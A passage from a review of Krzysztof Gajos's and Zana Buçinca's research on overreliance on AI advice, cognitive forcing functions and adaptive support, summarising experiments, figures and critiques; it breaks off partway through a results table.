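# Krzysztof Gajos, cognitive forcing and appropriate reliance on AI advice: the research and its critics

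## Reliance on AI advice: the terms and the evidence up to early 2021

Krzysztof Gajos, a computer scientist at Harvard University, leads the Intelligent Interactive Systems Group and studies how people work with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that are useful but sometimes wrong. One strand of the group's research concerns AI-supported decision-making, in which a program recommends, for example, a diagnosis or a treatment and a person makes the final choice. The group's central claim, stated on its research page, is that people do not consistently engage with each recommendation or explanation that an AI produces. Much of this work began with Zana Buçinca, then a doctoral student of Gajos. Buçinca is now on the faculty at MIT, according to a 2026 news item from Harvard's engineering school, SEAS.

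### The terms

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. If an AI advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 75, how many of the person's decisions are correct depends on which advice they accept.

| How the person treats the advice | Right advice accepted (of 75) | Wrong advice accepted (of 25) | Correct final decisions (of 100) |
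|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 75 | 25 | 75 |
| Accepts three in four, at random | about 56 | about 19 | about 62 |
| Accepts selectively | 70 | 10 | 85 |

The random accepter and the selective accepter take nearly the same amount of advice, 75 and 80 pieces, but their results differ by more than 20 cases. If the selective accepter would have scored 70 without advice, their score of 85 with it is higher than either the person or the AI would get alone. Researchers call this complementarity, and it is the usual reason for pairing a person with a machine.

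In real tasks with more than two options, a person can reject a wrong recommendation and still choose badly. Agreement with wrong advice also doesn't prove that the advice caused the mistake, since the person might have made the same mistake alone. A convincing test therefore needs a comparison group that decides without AI.

The idea of appropriate reliance comes from research on older kinds of automation. Lee and See's review, *Trust in Automation* (2004), opens with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See called overreliance misuse and underreliance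 disuse, terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997).

They also separated trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. They called trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and said it has good resolution when it rises and falls with the system's capability. The random accepter in the table accepts 75% of the advice, which matches the AI's accuracy, but cannot tell good advice from bad.

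Gajos did not coin "appropriate reliance", and his group has tended to use other words. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) uses "overreliance" and "calibrated trust"; the older phrase appears there only in the title of Lee and See's review. "Overreliance" has since spread to research on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, including *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025). In Mahesh the Geek's podcast episode *The Fragile Science of Human-AI Teams with Professor Krzysztof Gajos*, Gajos said that he had studied overreliance in decision support but had not looked at it very carefully for language models.

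Cognitive forcing is also a borrowed idea. Gajos told Mahesh the Geek that his group had found it in the medical literature. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*, Croskerry (2003) argued that errors of thinking underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that clinicians can learn to watch their own reasoning and stop such errors before they do harm. He described universal, generic and specific strategies, the last aimed at known pitfalls in clinical reasoning.

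Croskerry wanted to teach clinicians a habit of mind, whereas Buçinca and colleagues use "cognitive forcing function" to mean a step added at the moment of decision to interrupt quick judgement and prompt analysis, such as a checklist, a diagnostic time-out or a demand to rule out an alternative. They judged from the medical studies that such steps work better than teaching. The evidence for teaching is mixed. BestBETs, an online collection of short evidence reviews, lists a 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues with 191 final-year medical students. Its title reports the "ineffectiveness" of cognitive forcing strategies.

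### Why explanations were supposed to help

In the late 2010s the standard remedy for overreliance was explainable AI, which shows reasons alongside a recommendation. Researchers hoped that a doctor or judge would notice when the reasons made no sense and reject the advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, which uses the phrase "appropriate reliance", Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies that seemed to support this hope. They found that people with explained advice did better than people alone, but worse than the AI alone. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, the AI alone 87.0% and the two together 74.6%.

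People can add little to the work of an AI that is far more accurate than they are, so Bansal and colleagues ran studies, with 1,626 participants, on tasks where people and AI were about equally accurate. When judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, people scored 82% on their own and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence scored 89%, better than either alone, which is complementarity. Those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled. On book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, an explanation of its answer raised accuracy by 5% over showing confidence alone.

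In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues in Gajos's group offered a reason for such results. They argued that explainable AI rests on an unstated assumption that people study each explanation and use its content to tell sound advice from unsound. They challenged this assumption using dual-process theory from psychology, which distinguishes fast, automatic judgement by rules of thumb (System 1) from slow, deliberate analysis (System 2). People avoid analysis when they can because it takes effort. On this account, users form a general view of whether the AI is competent and follow its advice accordingly, instead of weighing each explanation. They may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

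Quick judgement is not a fault in itself. The group acknowledged that pattern recognition built on long experience is a large part of expertise, but noted that it can also mislead experts. The account fits the finding that explanations make wrong advice more persuasive. It is still an inference, because acceptance rates alone cannot show whether people judged quickly or read the explanation closely and found it convincing.

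### Predicting an AI is not the same as deciding with one

If people ordinarily skip explanations, a study that requires them to read explanations will overstate how much the explanations help. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested two shortcuts then common in the field. In the first, the proxy task, participants predict what an AI will decide instead of making a decision themselves. In the second, researchers ask people how much they trust or like a system and use the answers to predict how well they would perform with it.

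Both of their online experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. Each participant saw two styles of explanation. An inductive explanation showed four other plates that the AI treated as similar, leaving the participant to draw the conclusion. A deductive explanation listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised.

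In the proxy experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and had to predict the AI's answer. They predicted correctly 64% of the time with either style. They trusted the AI with example plates slightly more (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale), and 62% said they would prefer to use it.

The second experiment had 102 people make the actual decision: 18 without AI, 19 with recommendations but no explanations, and 65 with both. Preferences reversed, with 63% now preferring the AI that listed ingredients, and trust in that AI was also higher (3.68 against 3.44). But when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly only 48% of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with example plates. When the AI was right, the two styles did not differ significantly. A designer would have missed the advantage of example plates by relying on the proxy task, where performance did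 not differ, or on users' ratings of the real task, which were higher for ingredient lists.

Buçinca and colleagues suspected that effort explains the reversal. People predicting an AI's answer from an explanation have to read it, but people making the actual decision can ignore it and take the advice. In a follow-up that pointed the same way, eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the actual decision task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the example plates, as participants in the proxy experiment had. The researchers proposed that thinking aloud is a form of cognitive forcing. That is plausible, but the sample was small and different from the online one, and many of the eleven agreed with wrong advice more often when it came with example plates, the opposite of the online result.

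The practical warning is better supported than the explanation for it. The team repeated both online experiments and got the same main results, but the rating differences were small, and the team did not measure how closely participants read what they were shown. The study also does not show that explanations are useless, since people who saw them scored 74% overall, against 68% for people who saw only recommendations. Participants without AI scored 46%, no better than chance on a yes-or-no question, so they had little knowledge of their own with which to check the advice. Clinicians choosing a drug would probably be better able to check it.

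### The antidepressant experiment

Gajos and colleagues had already tested that in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021). They recruited clinicians online on 17 and 18 August 2019 and analysed the answers of 220 who prescribe antidepressants. Of these, 89% were psychiatrists, and ten years of prescribing experience was typical. Choosing an antidepressant is hard even for specialists, and a third of patients do not reach remission after trying up to four drugs.

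Each clinician chose a drug in 17 scenarios built from five invented patients. Five scenarios had no AI recommendation. Of the other twelve, eight had a good recommendation and four had a poor one. The researchers wrote the recommendations to control the errors. In one poor recommendation, the simulated AI put venlafaxine first for a patient whose heart disease made it a less suitable drug. The researchers told participants that each recommendation came from a different model, which kept anyone from learning how reliable "the AI" was.

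To score the choices, five specialists in psychiatric drugs, with an average of 26 years in practice, rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). The score therefore measures agreement with expert consensus.

Recommendations came with no explanation or with one of three kinds. A placebo explanation was only a statement that the advice drew on the patient's diagnosis codes. A feature-based explanation highlighted four items from the patient's history. A heuristic-based explanation gave relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

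| Condition | Mean score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Simulated AI alone | 0.667 |
| Clinicians without AI | 0.357 |
| Clinicians with AI, all advice | 0.356 |
| Clinicians with correct advice | 0.384 |
| Clinicians with wrong advice | 0.299 |
| Clinicians with wrong advice and a feature-based explanation | 0.262 |

Access to an AI that scored nearly twice as well as the clinicians did not change their overall score. When the advice was wrong, they scored significantly lower than they did unaided, which is overreliance in the strict sense because the comparison shows what they would have done alone. Their score was lowest when the wrong advice came with a feature-based explanation, at 0.262, significantly below the unaided 0.357. Jacobs and colleagues concluded that explanations do not cure overreliance and can make it worse. The first claim is secure, but the second is weaker, because the article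 reports no significant difference between wrong advice with a feature-based explanation and wrong advice with no explanation, where clinicians scored 0.298.

The clinicians did not notice that wrong advice made their choices worse. Their confidence in their choices was practically the same without advice (3.67 out of 5), with correct advice (3.65) and with wrong advice (3.62). They rated wrong advice as only slightly less helpful than correct advice. As in the food study, people's reports about a system were a poor guide to how they performed with it.

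Jacobs and colleagues stressed the danger of wrong advice, but their results also show underreliance. Correct advice raised the score only from 0.357 to 0.384, which was not a statistically significant difference. A clinician who always followed it would have scored 1. Even clinicians with no familiarity with machine learning chose the recommended drug in only 34% of cases, and those who called themselves extremely familiar with it did so in 5%.

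A rough calculation from the reported averages shows that failing to accept correct advice lowered the clinicians' overall score more than the harm from wrong advice did. Their score with AI was 0.356. It would have been about 0.375 if wrong advice had done no harm, and about 0.77 if they had accepted all the correct advice and handled the wrong advice as they did.

Some of that reluctance was reasonable. The clinicians didn't know how well any of the models had performed in the past, and the patients were hypothetical. All five expert raters worked in the northeastern United States, so a low score may partly reflect different prescribing habits. Even so, a design that only made these clinicians more sceptical of AI would have addressed overreliance, the smaller of their two losses. Buçinca and colleagues nonetheless set out to reduce overreliance in the cognitive forcing experiment they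 published in April 2021.

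## The 2021 cognitive forcing experiment and the objection that users dislike it

Explanations had not stopped people from accepting wrong advice, so Buçinca and colleagues kept the explanations but changed how people interacted with the AI. They predicted that steps that make people think would improve decisions when the AI was wrong, and so raise overall accuracy. They also predicted that people would like the most effective designs least. Judges and clinicians are hard and costly to recruit, so the researchers chose a nutrition task that lay people could do.

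### The meal task and the six designs

Each question showed a photograph of a meal in which one ingredient had far more carbohydrate than the others. Participants picked that ingredient from a list of about ten. They then picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from another list of about ten. Someone guessing would find the ingredient 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

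The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the other 25% it failed to recognise the high-carbohydrate ingredient and suggested replacing the next highest, which was a low-carbohydrate food. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so an attentive user could notice that, say, the rice in the photograph was missing from the list.

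| Design | Type | What participants saw |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Comparison group | The photograph and the two lists |
| Explanation | Simple explainable AI | Recognised ingredients and four suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrate and flavour, all at once |
| Uncertainty | Simple explainable AI | The same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure |
| On demand | Cognitive forcing | The same explanation, but only after clicking a button |
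| Update | Cognitive forcing | No advice until they had answered, then the explanation and a chance to change the answer |
| Wait | Cognitive forcing | A 30-second message that the AI was processing the image, then the explanation |

Buçinca and colleagues expected each forcing design to work differently. They thought people who ask for advice would be more inclined to read it, people who have already answered would be curious about why the AI disagrees, and people who have to wait would form their own idea to check the advice against.

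They recruited 260 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs. They paid each participant $2.50 for about 15 minutes, plus a $3 bonus for the top performer in each batch. They excluded 49 people who repeatedly chose ingredients that were not on the plate, and another 12 who saw only exploratory designs that the article does not report. Each of the remaining 199 used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. In designs that included an AI, its advice was wrong on three of the 12 questions.

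### Fewer errors on wrong advice, no gain overall

| Share of meals in which participants found the high-carbohydrate ingredient | No AI | Simple explainable AI | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Questions where the AI was right (approximation from the rows above) | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of correct answers from 0.08 to 0.27 and reduced overreliance, meaning agreement with the AI's wrong ingredient, from 0.64 to 0.48. Both differences were statistically significant. For the full decision, which also required choosing the best replacement, correct answers rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but the fall in overreliance from 0.30 to 0.26 was not significant.

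A good deal of overreliance remained. People who worked without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals, so participants in the forcing designs would have done better on those questions without the advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so designers have no basis for choosing among them.

Overall accuracy was nearly the same with forcing (0.57) as with simple explanations (0.56), and both were below the AI's own 0.75. Buçinca and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for questions where the AI was right, but it can be estimated from their averages. If a quarter of the advice is wrong, then for simple explanations 0.56 = 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.75 × *a*, where 0.08 is accuracy on wrong advice and *a* is accuracy on correct advice. This makes *a* about 0.72, and the same calculation gives about 0.67 for forcing. In 100 questions, forcing would add about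 five correct answers where the AI was wrong and lose about four where it was right.

These figures are approximate because they come from rounded, statistically adjusted averages, and the drop from 0.72 to 0.67 may be due to chance. If the drop is real, the value of forcing depends on how often the AI is wrong. If its effects per question stayed the same, forcing would lower overall accuracy with any AI that was wrong less than about one time in five. It could still be worthwhile where accepting wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

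### Less overreliance is not yet appropriate reliance

A design can reduce overreliance simply by making people accept less advice of every kind. Cognitive forcing seems to have done somewhat better than that, since overreliance fell by a quarter, while accuracy when the AI's advice was correct fell by only about 7%. But this comparison overstates the advantage of forcing, because people who reject correct advice can still find the right ingredient themselves, so their accuracy falls less than their acceptance of correct advice.

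Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance. Under that definition, whether a choice is appropriate depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, which the person could not know at the time. Someone who is right 60% of the time makes a good decision by following an AI that is right 90% of the time, even when the AI turns out to be wrong.

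Guo and colleagues define reliance as how often a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from their own. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each answer is to be right and picks the better one. A person can fall short of this ideal by following the AI too often or too rarely, which they call reliance loss. A person can also follow it at a sensible rate but in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

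They compare four scores to separate the two. *B* is the person's actual score, *R*₀ is the higher of the scores the person and the AI would each get alone, and *R* is the score the ideal decision-maker would get. *R*ₘ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as the person did.

- Reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)
- Discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

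Suppose *R*₀ is 75, *R* is 90, *R*ₘ is 87 and *B* is 78. Reliance loss is then 3/15, or 20% of the possible gain from combining person and AI, and discrimination loss is 9/15, or 60%. Making this person more sceptical would recover at most the 20% reliance loss.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed part of the data from Bansal and colleagues and found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this accounted for little of their loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The reanalysis also covered a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which online participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction at once, and others made their own first, as in the update design. Deciding first brought people closer to the right amount of reliance (lower reliance loss) but made them slightly worse at telling good advice from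 bad (higher discrimination loss).

The same analysis is impossible for most of the meal data because only participants in the update design gave an answer before seeing the advice. Later researchers usually collect that first answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 had people answer first and then revise. They also found no agreed measure of appropriate reliance. Ten studies counted every case where people accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice, ten looked at cases where the person and the AI had disagreed at first, and two assessed whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed.

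Answering before seeing the AI's advice is also one of Buçinca's forcing functions. Most of this research therefore studies people already under mild cognitive forcing, and it may understate how much they would rely on advice shown from the start.

In a related criticism, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call a decision biased only if participants had the information needed to find the best answer. Of 39 studies that claimed to have found bias, only ten met this standard. The criticism is weaker against the meal experiment, where participants could see the AI's mistake in the photograph.

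Jessica Hullman had raised a more basic question in a 2022 blog post, asking how much researchers learn when they find that interrupting people improves their decisions. Such a result may show only that people were not paying attention, which is plausible for online workers paid by the task. She thought the harder problems were those where people do think, but from mistaken beliefs. In a follow-up comment, she suggested treating the effect of forcing as a baseline for how much attention alone can achieve. A new kind of explanation would then have to improve decisions more than a plain instruction to stop and think. The 2021 experiment supplies such a baseline for one task, but it does not compare different explanations against it.

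### Who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing would mainly help people who already enjoy hard thinking, widening the gap between them and others. They therefore split participants at the median score on four questions from the standard Need for Cognition questionnaire. Overall, high scorers found the right ingredient in 67% of meals, compared with 44% for low scorers.

| When the AI was wrong | High Need for Cognition: simple → forcing | Low Need for Cognition: simple → forcing |
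|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient | 0.08 → 0.29 | 0.09 → 0.26 |
| Got both choices right | 0.02 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.06 (not significant) |
| Overreliance on the ingredient | 0.77 → 0.57 | 0.50 → 0.37 (not significant) |

The researchers concluded that cognitive forcing helped the high scorers more. That holds for the full decision, but high and low scorers improved almost equally at finding the ingredient. The researchers also tested each group separately, and a significant result in only one group does not establish that the groups differ.

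*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric violence-risk decisions. In that experiment, three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in Need for Cognition.

### What participants thought of the designs

After each set of questions, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

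| Statement | No AI | Simple explainable AI | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust this AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| I would like to use this system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| I found this task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| The system was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The only statistically significant difference between simple explainable AI and the forcing designs was in complexity. Participants did not trust the forcing designs significantly less or want to use them significantly less, and they did not find the task harder with them. They clearly preferred the forcing designs to having no AI.

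The abstract nonetheless reports that people gave the "least favorable subjective ratings" to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Part of the evidence is correlational. Participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust the system less and to want it less. These correlations do not show that forcing caused the dislike, because a person who catches an AI making mistakes has good reason to trust it less, whatever the design.

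The rest of the evidence comes from participants high in Need for Cognition, whose trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 with forcing and whose wish to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Both drops were significant, while neither rating changed significantly among low scorers. So the people who seemed to gain most from forcing liked it less, though their average ratings stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

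Later accounts often make the finding sound stronger. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write that people often found the most effective designs frustrating, although the 2021 questionnaire had no question about frustration. A 2025 news article in Communications of the ACM, *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, cites Buçinca for the statement that participants disliked the interventions.

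Buçinca and colleagues themselves warned that systems with forcing functions might attract fewer users, because people would resist them. They proposed adaptive support, which would add a forcing step only where it was likely to improve the decision. The group later pursued that idea.

### Later tests of forcing and friction

One way to make people think is to give them part of an explanation and have them work out the rest. De Jong and colleagues tested this in 2025. According to *AI Watchdog*, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions worked better.

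That result makes sense if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes. On this view, a forcing function changes how much effort thinking takes. Across the paper's five studies, with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the task alone. A complete solution can make checking easy, but a partial one leaves some of the work to the user.

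Ghosh and colleagues studied the same question in AI-assisted writing. Their 214 online participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, and in three of the tasks the plan contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step failed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

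The researchers concluded that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance most effectively. Overreliance was lowest in that group, but the difference was significant only when compared with the what-if group. Neither group's overreliance differed significantly from that of the group with no prompt.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, even linked the assumptions prompt to less accurate feedback than no prompt. That analysis may contain an error, because it also shows participants doing better on the tasks with planted errors, while the raw figures show them doing worse. Accuracy may have been coded in reverse. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence in either direction.

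Its results on effort are clearer, and they are evidence against the objection. Overall mental workload did not differ significantly between the four groups. In separate interviews, ten of the 12 people who had tried both prompts and the version without them said they would want at least one of the prompts in their everyday AI tools.

Chatbot users have been less receptive to such friction. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with six deliberately awkward versions of it, and with no AI. One version required prompts of at least 20 words and replied with about half as much text as the user had typed. Another hid its reply after 15 seconds, and a third answered only with questions.

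All six versions increased workload and frustration compared with the ordinary chatbot. They also took longer, on average, than writing without AI, which removes one of the main reasons for using a chatbot. One participant called supplying 100 words to get 50 back "not a good trade-off". But all six gave people a stronger sense that the writing was their own, and most helped them remember it. Frustration rose least with the version closest to the update design, in which users drafted a reply before seeing the chatbot's, so the kind of effort seems to matter as well as the amount.

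Reactions also vary between people. Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, gave six designers an AI tool for generating ideas and disrupted its output by hiding every second word, slowing the text down or replacing ideas with cryptic metaphors. Two designers rejected the disruptions as obstacles. The others mostly worked with them, and one described the metaphors as liberating.

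One of the two participants who objected had copied the AI's output word for word when no disruption prevented it. Kocaballi and colleagues suggest that the people who most need friction are the least likely to accept it. This would be a serious problem for forcing functions if it were generally true, but the evidence comes from very few people. All of them also faced the disruptions in the same order, so tiredness may explain some of the resistance. The suggestion also fits poorly with the 2021 results, in which people low in Need for Cognition did not mind forcing.

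### Dislike is not the same as non-adoption

These studies measured ratings, workload and stated preferences within a single session. None gave people a tool with a forcing step they could switch off and then recorded whether they kept using the step and the tool over the following weeks. The claim that users will not adopt such designs is therefore still a prediction.

People often state this objection as fact. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that users of consumer products typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, though he thought professionals in fields such as healthcare might accept more friction. The article gives no data for either claim. Kocaballi and colleagues also write that inescapable friction drives people away, but they cite earlier work for this, and their own sessions lasted an hour at most.

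Chen and Gero come closest to observing resistance, because they logged what people did as well as what they said. To reach the 20-word minimum, one participant padded ordinary requests with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier replies into new prompts. Both kept using the tool but avoided the thinking that the rule was meant to prompt. The same could happen if an employer or hospital made a forcing step compulsory, and it would not show up in figures on how many people used the tool.

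## From catching AI errors to building skill and adapting help, 2022 to 2026

In the 2021 experiment, people in the forcing designs accepted less wrong advice, but nobody measured whether they thought harder about the AI's explanations, as the group's theory held. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this indirectly by measuring what people learned, since people can't learn from an explanation they haven't thought about. Learning also mattered in its own right. Workers pick up skills when colleagues help them with hard decisions, which is called incidental learning, and they might lose this if the help came from an AI.

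### Learning from explanations without recommendations

Participants saw two meals and decided which contained more of a given nutrient. Each answer depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Every participant answered three questions on each of eight facts, first without help, then with some kind of help, and then without help again.

Two kinds of help involved no AI. After answering, people learned whether they were right, either with or without an explanation. The remaining help came from a simulated "Meal Assistant", whose design differed between the experiments. Its advice was always correct, but participants were told it might not be.

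Gajos and Mamykina measured learning as the share of possible improvement that a person achieved. Someone who rose from 50% on the first questions to 75% on the last scored 0.5.

| What the AI showed | People | Learning with the AI | Learning from "right" or "wrong" alone | Learning from "right" or "wrong" plus an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation at once | 251 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
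| Recommendation and explanation after the person's own answer | 268 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three AI designs improved people's immediate decisions. Only the explanation without a recommendation taught people significantly more than being told whether they were right or wrong, and a replication with at least 270 people had the same result. People had to work out which meal the explanation favoured before they could use it.

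The result in the middle row counts against the 2021 update design, in which people answer before they see the AI's advice. Participants used the advice, since their final answers were better than their first ones, but they learned nothing measurable from it. Gajos and Mamykina suggested that the design may reduce overreliance by making people reflect on what they already know and trust their own judgement, without weighing the AI's explanation. If so, it would protect people only when their first answer was good. The result is widely relevant because most of the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed also had people answer first.

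However, answering first does not by itself prevent learning. People who were told "right" or "wrong" and given an explanation had also answered first, and they learned a good deal from the same explanations. But they knew for certain whether they had been right, while the Meal Assistant's users did not. Some of those users may have read the explanation but not trusted it enough to remember it.

The explanation-only result has limits too. Each AI design was tested in its own experiment with different participants, so comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons within them. Participants answered the final questions only minutes after receiving help. People high in Need for Cognition also gained more from explanations alone (0.388) than people low in it (0.255). Because the AI never made a mistake, the experiments could not show what happens when an explanation alone supports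 a wrong answer.

### Explaining why A rather than B

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, still showed people the AI's recommendation but changed the explanation that came with it. Most AI explanations list the reasons for the AI's choice. Psychology research suggests that people who ask "why A?" usually mean "why A rather than B?", where B is what they expected. An explanation that compares the two can directly address what the person has misunderstood.

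To guess B, the researchers trained a model on the choices that lay people made without help. For each question, the model picked the most likely human answer that differed from the AI's. The system then identified how the two options differed, and GPT-4 described the differences in prose. One question concerned Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. Participants read that many people would choose resistance training for her, and that the AI suggested pilates because it does more for flexibility.

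In the experiment, 628 online participants chose among seven exercises for each fictional person. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with their assigned kind of help, then five more alone. The simulated AI was right on ten of the 14.

| Kind of help | Score on the final unaided questions | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | – |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 0.39 | 0.58 |
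| Contrast with a likely human choice | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, given first | 0.43 | 0.59 |

People who saw the AI's choice contrasted with a likely human choice learned significantly more than people who saw only the reasons for the AI's choice, so a recommendation does not always prevent learning. It is less clear that the contrasting choice must be one the person might have made. A random contrasting choice also produced significantly more learning than no AI, and the advantage of a likely choice over a random one was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues pointed out that even a random exercise was often a sensible option in this task. A random drug would usually not be a sensible option for a patient, so which contrasting choice is shown may matter more in medicine.

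The contrasts improved people's skill but did not help them catch the AI's errors. Accuracy with AI help was about the same for the ordinary explanation (0.58) and the likely contrast (0.56), and overreliance did not fall. On questions the AI got wrong, people answered 14% correctly across the AI designs, compared with 29% for people without AI. One likely reason is that B was also a poor choice whenever the AI was wrong, so the comparison made the AI's answer look better than it was.

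Answering first did not reduce overreliance here either. The researchers thought that explaining why a person's own choice was worse might be persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of deciding alone. Participants felt less competent and less free when the AI criticised an answer they had already given than when they saw the contrast before deciding, but they did not find the task more mentally demanding. This suggests that some of the dislike of the update design comes from being corrected rather than from the effort of thinking.

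People who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking gained more, reaching 0.52 with the likely contrast, compared with 0.42 for low scorers.

### A system that chooses the help

No single design had worked for every person and purpose, so Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues built a system that chooses what kind of help to give on each question. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024) describes the system. The work has since appeared in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*, according to Harvard SEAS.

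Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. When the simulated AI was wrong, it recommended the worse set and gave a reason that was true but irrelevant. For example, it might recommend running to someone who wanted flexibility, because running made full use of the person's capacity for exertion.

Before each question, the system records five facts, which together make up the *state*:

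- whether the person is high or low in Need for Cognition
- which consideration decides the question: intensity, goal, safety or a medical condition
- whether the AI's recommendation is right or wrong
- how well the person has done so far on questions about that consideration
- how well the person did on a few unaided questions at the start

The first item and the last three have two values each, and the consideration has four, which gives 64 states. In each state the system can offer no help, an explanation only, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that reveals both.

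The system learns from a reward, *r* = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*d*. Here *p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and 0 if not, and *d* is defined the same way for a later unaided question about the same consideration. The reward depends only on current accuracy when λ is 0 and only on learning when λ is 1.

Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, then estimates the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of giving help *a* in state *s*. It goes through recorded decisions and adjusts each estimate towards what happened:

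*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The learning rate α sets the size of each adjustment. The term with γ adds the value of the best help available in the next state, *s*′, so γ sets how much the future counts. Once the estimates settle, the system gives whichever help has the highest value in the current state. These rules are called a policy.

The recorded decisions came from 142 people, who each answered 24 questions with help that the researchers assigned largely at random. Learning from stored data let the researchers inspect each policy before anyone used it. But the data were thin, with 3,408 decisions spread over 256 combinations of state and help, or about 13 for each.

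Buçinca and colleagues argued for reinforcement learning partly because it can account for how help now affects a person later. Only their learning policy, with γ set to 0.99, accounted for these later effects. They set γ to 0 for the accuracy policy, so it chose the help that had worked best in each state.

The accuracy policy mostly showed advice when the AI was right and withheld it when the AI was wrong. For people low in Need for Cognition, it sometimes offered the on-demand button instead of withholding advice. This had a similar effect, because these people had clicked the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for those high in Need for Cognition.

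### What the adaptive system improved

The researchers tested the policies on new participants, 316 in one experiment and 964 in another. The larger experiment added a policy that rewarded accuracy and learning equally, and two more comparison groups.

| Share of aided questions answered correctly | 316 people: high Need for Cognition | 316 people: low | 964 people: high | 964 people: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
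| Accuracy policy | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Combined policy | – | – | 0.72 | 0.73 |
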